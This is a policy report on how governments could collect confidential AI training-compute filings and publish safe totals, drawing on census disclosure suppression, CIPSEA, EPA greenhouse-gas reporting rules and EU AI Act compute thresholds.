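# Publishing totals from confidential company filings: energy, emissions and census practice as a model for AI training compute

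## Training compute, confidential filings and published totals

Official business statistics are totals that a government agency compiles from figures that individual companies regard as secret. For example, a census bureau publishes an industry's sales, an energy agency publishes how much fuel power plants burned, and an environmental agency publishes the amounts of gases that factories released. The agency promises to keep each company's figures confidential, and before publishing any totals it checks whether a reader could use them to work out what a single company reported. Agencies have done this for decades, and the practice has its own laws, terms and mathematical methods.

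The same approach might work for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. Regulators base rules on it and forecasters use it in their predictions, but the companies that train the largest models have mostly stopped publishing it. If they filed their figures confidentially with a government, the government could publish a total, though the very small number of companies filing would be a problem.

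### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. After every batch of text, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

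Nobody counts them one by one. A rule of thumb appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the count to six:

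training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those active parameters.

The result covers the training of the finished model but not the experiments that led up to it, which can use more compute than the training itself. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending as they prepared to list on the stock market, and Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of it at both companies.

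Researchers want to know training compute because models trained on more of it generally perform better, so a comparison between two models means little without it. Governments use it to trigger regulation, since a regulator can apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028. Forecasters project compute forward and use the trend to predict capability. They need compute and capability figures for the same models, but Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found both for only seven of 62 selected models. Costa measured capability as the length of task a model can complete half the time.

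### What developers still publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These are the inputs to the calculation above, so a developer that withholds them also withholds its training compute and most of what others would need to estimate it.

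*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they made public about their flagship models. Two of them, IBM and Writer, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Neither develops models at the largest scale. IBM put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The models that probably used the most compute came from the companies that published least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because developers making huge investments in computing see its scale as a competitive advantage. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2024 index but gave no figure for 2025. The share of companies submitting a report also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the index team approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025.

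Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 releases of downloadable models and found that only two fully met the index's requirement on final-run compute. Across successive releases in the same model families, later releases lost credit on a compute criterion in ten cases and gained it in six. The standard is strict, and some reports that failed it did give chip-hours or a compute budget. Of the 41 releases, 37 also stated the size of their training data, and anyone who can download a model can count its parameters, so outsiders can multiply the two to estimate compute. This is why Costa, drawing largely on Epoch AI's data, had a compute figure for all 35 downloadable models in the sample but none for 19 of the 27 closed ones. Those 19 include every closed model in the sample released in 2026. The sample is not a census, but the split is too clean to be an accident of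 how the models were selected.

*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) sorted 754 notable models released since 2010 into three groups: those whose developers had published energy or emissions figures, those whose developers had published only the compute or model weights from which others could estimate them, and those whose developers had published neither. By early 2025, most new models fell into the third group.

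Where the inputs are missing, outsiders can estimate training compute in two other ways. The first uses hardware and training time. OpenAI said in 2020 that training iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took as much work as a single V100 chip does in roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, but training typically uses perhaps 30% of that peak, so Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by 125 × 10¹² and by 0.3 to reach 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second uses test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model whose developer has published nothing. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times the true figure. Epoch AI does not apply the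 method to "reasoning" models, because they do much extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would explain.

These figures vary widely in quality. Epoch AI's best grade means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 either way. Its worst, "speculative", allows a factor of 31, so a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could mean anything from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. For one of them, Inflection-2, it used a total the developer had announced. For eight others it gave no number, only a judgement that the model must have passed the threshold. Academic work inherits these gaps. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) had to rely on a single website's estimates of parameter and token counts to include large proprietary models. In September 2026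 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. More capable models have come out since, but Grok 4 probably still holds the record because outsiders cannot estimate their training compute.

### Filings, cells and withheld figures

A government could ask developers directly how much compute they use for training. EU law already requires them to notify regulators when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but those notices don't inform the public. Under the approach used by statistical agencies, each developer would file its figures with an agency, which would keep them confidential and publish a table of totals.

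How such a table works is easiest to see in an ordinary trade. Here are the sales of hardware stores in an invented state:

| County | Stores | Sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 14 | 31 |
| Brook | 9 | 22 |
| Clay | 2 | D |
| Dale | 11 | 19 |
| Whole state | 36 | 84 |

Each store that sent in a form is a respondent, and each published number is a cell. The 31 for Ashby is a total, like the 84 at the foot, because it adds up 14 filings. The D in Clay's row marks a cell that the agency has suppressed, or withheld. Clay has only two stores, so readers could have learned too much about each of them from a published figure. The notation comes from the US Census Bureau, which withholds a cell when it has very few contributors or when one or two large ones dominate it, according to the bureau's *Disclosure*. The bureau does not treat the number of establishments as secret, so the 2 stays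 in the table.

In this field, "disclosure" means that a reader can work out one respondent's figure, exactly or closely, from what the agency published. An agency can therefore disclose a company's sales without printing them. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* expressly defines disclosure to include data that permit this deduction.

The table above fails to hide Clay's figure, because subtracting the three visible counties from the state total (84 − 31 − 22 − 19) gives 12. Statisticians call this back-calculation. To prevent it, the agency must withhold a second county's figure, which is called complementary suppression. If it withholds Dale's, readers learn only that Clay and Dale together sold 31, and they lose a harmless figure for Dale. The agency can still publish the state total unchanged.

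### Who might work out the secret

How much a cell reveals depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose the agency had published Clay's total of 12, and the two stores had sold 9 and 3.

A member of the public would learn little more than that neither store sold more than 12. The owner of the larger store could subtract its own 9 from 12 and learn that the other store sold 3. When a total covers only two respondents, each can always work out the other's figure, even if the public can't. This is why statistical agencies worry more about competitors than about the public.

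Competitors can also work out a rival's figure by pooling their own. If the owner of one of Brook's nine stores subtracts that store's sales from the total of 22, the result is only the combined sales of the other eight. Eight owners who shared their figures, however, could calculate the ninth store's sales exactly. In general, a group that subtracts its own figures from a total obtains the sum for everyone outside the group, which reveals an individual figure when only one respondent is outside. Such collusion is far-fetched among hardware stores, but it becomes easier to imagine as the number of respondents falls.

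Information about AI developers can be pooled without a conspiracy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that some developers mainly rent their computing from other companies, and a cloud company that served two or three of them could know a good deal about the computing of each. Outside estimates can also provide some of this information. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI could convert into an approximate stock of chips. Developers also use their chips to serve customers, so such a figure limits training compute but doesn't determine it. Still, suppose the published total for five developers is 10 units. If one of them used 4 and has good reason to think that three smaller rivals together used between 1 and 2, it can work out, without speaking to anyone, that the remaining rival used between 4 and 5.

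### How many developers would file

National business statistics usually draw on hundreds or thousands of firms, so most cells are safe to publish and the agency's work goes into the few that could reveal an individual firm's data. In a table of frontier developers, the companies that train models with about as much compute as any in the world at the time, almost every cell could carry that risk.

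In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking five companies as the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The group is larger if it includes every developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI placed 33 models above that threshold in mid-2025, and they came from 12 developers: these five and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu (now Z.ai). That list is more than a year old and other developers have surely passed the threshold since, so 12 indicates only the order of magnitude. A single government would reach fewer, since seven of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia.

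Adding more models would not help much, because the information being protected belongs to the company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on the list, but they would still count as only three respondents in a table of developers. Training compute is also unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's figures for 25 of the models add up to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 accounts for more than a third of that. Agencies have tests for cells in which one contributor has such a large share, and a total for all 12 developers might not pass them.

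## The legal promises under which companies file

How fully companies report their figures depends partly on what the government may do with them. US law provides for two kinds of promise. A statistical agency promises to use a company's figures only for statistics, so no other part of government can use them against the company. A regulator, which collects figures in order to act on them, promises only to keep the commercially sensitive ones from the public.

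### Figures that only statisticians may use

In *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, Anderson and Seltzer trace the first promise to the late nineteenth century, when government statisticians were trying to get full and accurate answers from businesses. Officials argued that firms would answer properly only if they were confident that regulators, tax authorities, congressional investigators, journalists and competitors could not obtain the replies.

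Two laws now contain this guarantee. Title 13 of the US Code governs the Census Bureau. Its section 9, which appears in the Bureau's *Title 13*, bars officials from using a company's answers for anything but statistics and from publishing anything that could identify the company. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, lets other federal agencies make a similar promise. The 2002 text, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes, prohibits any administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement or court use that affects a particular respondent, as well as release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

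Suppose a developer filed its training compute with a statistical agency under a CIPSEA pledge, and the figure showed that the company had passed a legal threshold without telling the regulator. The agency could use the figure in a national total or other statistical work, but it could not tell the regulator, who would have to find out some other way. However, under a clause in the official text on govinfo, the US government's site for legal documents, an agency may hand over a filing so that prosecutors can pursue a false statement in it. A developer would therefore be safer truthfully reporting a figure above the threshold than filing a false one.

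Officials who break the promise commit a serious crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The penalty clause, also on govinfo, applies to anyone who has sworn to protect the data and wilfully gives them to a person or agency not entitled to them. Title 13 also allows up to five years in prison.

The promise did not always protect the copies that companies kept of their census forms. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wanted the copies that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept. The Supreme Court decided in 1961 that the company had to produce them, because the law bound only the officials who received the forms. Anderson and Seltzer (2005) recount that Congress overturned the ruling the following year, and section 9 now protects retained copies from legal process. A law on compute filings would need a similar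 clause, since developers would also keep copies and anyone suing them could ask for those copies.

Congress can also remove legal protection. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 allowed the Commerce Department to share census data with other agencies for use in the war. Developers asked to file compute figures might reasonably wonder whether a future Congress would treat those figures as a military matter.

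A pledge of confidentiality doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Title 13 makes the Census Bureau's five-yearly economic census compulsory, but CIPSEA only protects data that an agency has some other power to collect or that companies volunteer. When thousands of companies respond, a statistician can estimate what a few missing ones would have reported. But if one of five frontier AI developers declined to answer, the total for training compute would be of little use.

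### Figures that a regulator may act on

A regulator needs to know which company a figure belongs to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can use a factory's report to decide whether the factory has broken the law, and it can write new rules based on many such reports. It promises confidentiality only for data that qualify as confidential business information (CBI), the legal category for company data that an agency must protect from release.

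Confidential commercial information is a broad category. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had asked for the sums that individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer's training compute would probably qualify if the developer never publishes it and files it under such an assurance.

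EPA staff who release CBI without authority can be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act, which covers federal employees generally. The penalties are a fine, up to one year in prison and the loss of the employee's job.

| | Statistical agency under Title 13 or CIPSEA | Regulator holding CBI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of one company's figure | Statistics only | Enforcement, rule-making and statistics |
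| Release of one company's figure | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Barred if the figure qualifies as CBI |
| Publication of totals | The purpose of collecting the data | Allowed if a total reveals no CBI |
| Longest prison term for an official | Five years | One year |

A government that wanted compute figures both to enforce a threshold and to publish totals would have to collect them as a regulator or collect them twice, because figures collected under a statistical pledge could not be used for enforcement. Collecting them as a regulator gives developers a reason to report as little as the rules permit.

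### How the EPA sorts greenhouse-gas data

Through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, the EPA publishes totals from data that it also protects. Congress called for the programme in a spending law for 2008, and the EPA set it up under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which gives it a general power to demand information about air pollution. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) lists three kinds of respondent: industrial sites that emit greenhouse gases with the warming effect of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, suppliers of fuels and industrial gases whose products would release that much, and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. According to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), the programme covers 47 source categories and has received reports from more than 8,000 emitters and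 suppliers.

The EPA normally decides confidentiality claims one at a time. For greenhouse gas reporting, it sorts the data into categories and rules on each category by regulation. The EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting* explains that there were so many respondents, and so many items on each form, that separate decisions would have delayed the release of data not entitled to confidentiality. The agency proposed the new approach in July 2010, issued final rulings for 34 parts of the programme in May 2011, and has added others as the forms have changed. Under these rulings, a plant's production could be confidential, for example, but its emissions were public.

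Ruling on confidentiality claims by category would help even with a dozen developers, when an agency could easily decide claims one by one. Each company would know before it filed which of its figures the public would see, and the agency would not have to argue over the same item with each developer.

Under section 114, information that the EPA obtains is public unless it would reveal a trade secret, and "emission data" are public even then. The usual justification is that people have a right to know what a factory puts into the air they breathe. The Act also allows citizens to sue polluters, which would be difficult if emissions were secret.

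This rule caused trouble because many factories calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. A plant might multiply the amount of a raw material it used by the carbon that the material contains. EPA regulations define emission data to include information necessary to determine the amount emitted, so these inputs seemed to be public too, and companies wanted to hide some of them from competitors. In August 2011 the EPA postponed the reporting of some inputs until 2013 and of others until 2015. In October 2014 it decided that where publishing an input would be a problem, the company would enter it into a software tool that checks the emissions figure when the company submits its report. The EPA does not collect the input, and the company has to keep fuller records.

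The same arrangement would suit training compute, which developers can also calculate from inputs they regard as sensitive. A developer could enter its parameter and token counts into a checking tool and file only the result. The compute figure for Llama 3.1-405B, for example, would also fit a model with 200 billion parameters trained on about 32 trillion tokens. The agency could check the arithmetic without holding either number, but it would still have to trust the inputs unless it could inspect the developer's records.

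In a June 2014 notice, *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, the EPA announced a plan to publish aggregated versions of figures that it had already ruled to be confidential business information (CBI). It wanted them mainly for the national greenhouse-gas inventory that the United States submitted each year under the UN climate treaty. The notice cites 40 CFR 2.202(f), part of the agency's confidentiality rules. Under this provision, EPA offices must consider whether they can get a company's consent to release useful parts of its records, for example "in the form of industry-wide aggregates, multi-year averages or totals".

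That passage is about consent, so it only weakly supports publishing totals without asking. The EPA relied more on the argument that a figure combining enough companies is no longer CBI, because it reveals nothing confidential about any of them. It asked for public comment on the plan, though its rules did not require this, and set four criteria that every total would have to meet. In its notice, the EPA also pointed out that the practice was common. The US Geological Survey publishes totals from the confidential reports of thousands of mineral companies, and a trade association of heating and cooling manufacturers does the same with its members' shipments.

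An agency that held compute figures as CBI could make the same argument, since it isn't specific to pollution. The agency's totals would have to conceal the individual figures.

### A reporting duty that a later government can drop

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse-gas reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories. It would keep the requirement for most of the oil and gas industry but suspend it until 2034. EPA (2025) argued that the reporting programme was not directly related to a potential regulation and did nothing material for health or the environment, and that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, object that the proposal dismisses the many ways other federal bodies, states and companies use the data. They also warn that its legal argument, if courts accepted it, would limit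 the EPA's authority to collect greenhouse-gas data in future.

Meanwhile the agency has twice postponed the deadline for filing 2025 figures, which was originally 31 March 2026. A rule issued in February moved it to 30 October, and environmental groups challenged that delay in a federal appeals court in April, as Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026) reported. On 8 October EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, saying it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal. The proposal was still pending, so companies remained legally required to report, but the data had stopped arriving.

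Some companies that must file would rather keep the programme. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) describes oil and gas firms that publicly urged the EPA to preserve it while privately pressing for weaker rules on methane. One industry consultant predicted that a new calculation method would raise some companies' reported methane emissions by four to ten times. The firms valued an official reporting system but objected to the results the new method would produce. AI developers could take the same position on compute, supporting a common standard while arguing about which experiments and failed runs it should include.

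The EPA treated oil and gas differently because Congress had in 2022 specifically required that industry to report, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. Reporting in the other categories rested on the spending law and the EPA's general power to collect information. The explicit statute therefore made the duty harder to abolish, although it would not keep the figures coming if the suspension to 2034 took effect. A compute series would need to run for years to be much use to forecasters, so a duty that depended on one administration's reading of a general power would be a poor basis for it.

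### Which governments receive compute figures now

The European Union has the strongest legal claim to training compute figures. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets this condition. Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act exempts some openly released models from the documentation requirement, but not those that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above the threshold does. The Commission can therefore obtain a figure for every model above the threshold on the EU market, including those of American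 and Chinese developers.

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets, with exceptions for purposes such as enforcement and national security. It does not mention totals. The Commission could follow the EPA's reasoning and treat a safe total as unprotected, but a developer could object that it supplied its figures for supervision and never agreed to their use in statistics. The Act does provide for one publication, a list of the models with systemic risk, though the Commission must protect trade secrets when publishing it. The EU's rules on data-centre energy are clearer, expressly keeping data on individual sites confidential while providing for published totals.

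The United States came close to a similar system. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was finished. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as defunct.

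The Defense Production Act remains in force, and another president could use it again. Its confidentiality clause bars the release of information that a company has asked the government to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The clause does not deal with totals, but the Commerce Department has long published industry-wide findings from surveys under the same law, such as studies of defence suppliers. Publishing a compute total would have been consistent with that practice, though neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for it.

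In September 2026 the White House reached a new agreement with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Commitments on controls, audits and oversight do not amount to a duty to file compute figures with the government. An outside auditor might examine a company's compute records, but an agency could not compile a total from records that stayed with the auditor and the company.

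| Arrangement | Compute figures the government can obtain | Publishing totals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute on request | Unaddressed, apart from a list of models |
| US order of 2023 and unfinished Commerce rule | None now | Unaddressed, though the department publishes totals from similar surveys |
| White House accord of 2026 | None among its announced subjects | Unaddressed |

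The best-known proposals for giving governments more knowledge of compute come from researchers and don't include official statistics. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI progress. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed requiring developers and cloud companies to report large training runs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both papers focused mainly on what governments could see. Publishing a total from the reports would go further by informing people outside government who currently depend on estimates.

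California has taken that step for a different kind of AI data. Its 2025 frontier AI law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to collect reports of serious safety incidents and, from 2027, to publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The law uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define which developers it covers, but it does not require them to file their compute totals.

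### Whether compute is a trade secret

American and European laws define a trade secret in similar terms. The information must have commercial value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Leading developers can make a good case that training compute qualifies. Competitors can already see how well a model performs. If they also knew its training compute, they could judge how much of that performance came from using more compute and how much from better methods, and plan their own investments around that. Wan and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why developers don't disclose compute.

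The case is weaker for some figures than for others. Anyone can already calculate the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, and cloud companies may know roughly what their customers use. The secret also loses value over time, because a rival choosing the size of its next model gains far more from knowing the compute of a competitor's latest run than that of a run three years old. And a rival couldn't build the model from the number alone. Still, outside estimates don't defeat the claim, because they may be wrong by a factor of three and an exact figure would therefore reveal a lot.

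Lawmakers could decide that the public interest outweighs confidentiality, as Congress did for emissions. They could argue that advanced AI, like pollution, puts people outside the companies at risk, and that the public cannot check whether a regulator is applying a compute threshold properly if compute is secret. But emissions are themselves harmful, whereas compute only indirectly indicates what a model might be able to do. Developers can use a lot of compute to train a harmless model, and improved methods let them reach the same capability with less. The case for publishing each company's figure is therefore weaker than it was for emissions. The case for publishing whether a model has crossed a threshold is stronger, because legal duties follow from that.

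The US Constitution would restrict such a law but might not prevent it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned test data that pesticide makers had to submit, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. If the government promises to keep them confidential and then publishes them, it may owe the owner compensation, but not if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed publication. Congress would therefore have more freedom with future filings than with figures that developers had already submitted under a promise of confidentiality. That freedom has limits, because in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients.

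An agency could publish a total without settling any of this, as long as the total did not reveal any individual developer's figure. If it did, the agency would need that developer's consent or a law making the figure public.

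## Choosing what to count and who must file

Before using its power to collect compute figures, a government agency has to decide what each figure describes, which operations it includes and which companies must file. If one developer reported only its final training run and another also included a year of experiments, their total would mean very little.

### Runs, models, companies and buildings

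The smallest unit an agency could count is a training run. A run occupies certain chips for a certain time, so a developer can document it from its own logs. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that developers could be moving towards updating their models continuously, with no obvious start or finish. A developer could also split one run into several to stay below a reporting threshold.

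Legal duties mostly attach to models, and forecasters want to compare a model's compute with its capabilities. But it is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. Any later work on the model by the same company counts as part of that model, even after release. This rule is easy to apply, but a model's compute figure can keep growing for as long as its developer works on it, so an agency would have to revise totals it had already published.

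A yearly total for each developer avoids the problem. It covers all the training a company did in a calendar year, for any model, and the company splits a run that spans two years according to when the chips did the work. Yearly totals are the easiest to add up. But they give little information about the largest models, since a total of 10²⁷ FLOP could come from one enormous run or twenty moderate ones.

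An agency could also count by data centre, as energy surveys do. Inspectors can visit a building and read its electricity meter. But the same building may train a model for one customer and answer queries for another, and a single training run can spread over several sites. Data-centre figures are therefore more useful for checking a developer's filing than for replacing it.

The best choice for a published series is probably the developer's yearly total, with a separate entry on the form for each large model. These entries would add little work for companies. Erben and colleagues expect that any major developer already tracks its compute carefully because compute is so expensive.

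### What goes into a compute figure

The AI Act's threshold refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. As a general rule, the European Commission takes this to mean all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run. It also includes generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) if the data are private. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

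The Commission leaves out compute that improved the model only by teaching the staff something, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. It also excludes safety tests and other evaluations, the training of a separate "reward model" that grades answers, and the training of a larger model that the new one learned to imitate (a technique called distillation). The guidelines use a narrower definition for models without systemic risk, counting only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

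Erben and colleagues propose a different test, which would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Compute used to generate synthetic data that another developer could reuse would therefore not count. They argue that a company generating such data itself should not report more compute than one that bought the same data. They concede that this fits poorly with the Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

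Both rules cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the results. The attempts can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models use a much smaller share of their compute this way, but Erben and colleagues estimate that training after the main run took roughly 20% of the budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B took only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training.

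A hypothetical example shows how much the definition of training compute matters. A developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts. This takes 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at only two FLOP per parameter per token because generating text doesn't update the parameters. The developer then trains the model on half of those tokens at six FLOP per parameter per token, which takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another of the company's models, with 200 billion parameters, generates 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Experiments and failed runs take 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

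| Compute in 10²⁴ FLOP | Pre-training only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | All research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Experiments and failed runs | – | – | – | 9.5 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **8.5** | **10.5** | **20.0** |

The largest total is more than three times the smallest. The model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule but not under Erben and colleagues' rule. Its total under the Commission's rule would have dropped to 8.5 if the developer had used publicly accessible synthetic data, which the guidelines exempt.

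Counting compute inherited from an earlier model raises the figure again. If the developer had started from the parameters of an older model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission's rule would add that amount, bringing the total to 14.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This makes sense for judging what one model can do, but a national total would count the older model's training once for itself and again for every model built on it. Erben and colleagues consider the extreme case of a developer combining ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one. They would count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than the sum of 10²⁶, though they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

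The Commission lets developers use any method that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Developers describe their method and report to two significant figures. For the invented model, whose true total is 10.5, any report from 8.1 to 15 would be within the margin, so an honest estimate could fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In a total for many companies, such errors would partly cancel out if some developers guessed high and others low, but developers who want to avoid the threshold have a reason to guess low.

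The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and may amend or withdraw them as the technology changes. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the amendment dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and the setting up of national authorities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026. This is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, but a company preparing a notice would be wise to check for a newer version.

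### A fixed line or a moving one

A reporting threshold determines how many companies file, and proposals vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international AI agreements, which would license or monitor training above thresholds ranging from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some also set limits on a cluster's processing speed, which apply even when no one is training a model on it.

A fixed threshold is simple, and developers can plan around it, but it covers more models as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues estimate that training runs grow four- to five-fold a year, so the largest become ten times larger in about a year and a half. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission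 to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this, even though, according to its *General FAQ*, it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A moving threshold would make it harder for developers to plan, and a leading company could shift it by choosing when to disclose its own training compute.

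A published threshold could also reveal confidential data. If the agency set it at a tenth of the largest run in its filings, anyone could multiply by ten and learn the size of the leading developer's largest run. To prevent this, the agency would have to base the threshold on public estimates or move it in large steps.

Statisticians also need a moving threshold less than regulators do, because they can collect figures above a low, fixed threshold and later count the models above any higher one. But a low threshold brings in many small companies. When the Commission set 10²³ FLOP as its guide to which models are general-purpose, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. Two hundred models at exactly 10²³ FLOP would add up to only 4% of the estimate for Grok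 4, so lowering the threshold that far would add a lot of paperwork and hardly change the total.

### Which company files

Business statistics usually group together all the sites that one company owns or controls. Compute filings would need the same rule, or a developer could divide its training among subsidiaries that each stayed below the reporting threshold. Grouping also matters for confidentiality, because a parent company already knows what its subsidiaries used, so including two of them in a total protects other companies' figures no better than including one. Minority stakes are harder to handle. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, competes with it and rents it chips. The two should file separately, but the agency could not assume that Google knows as little about Anthropic's compute as an ordinary rival would.

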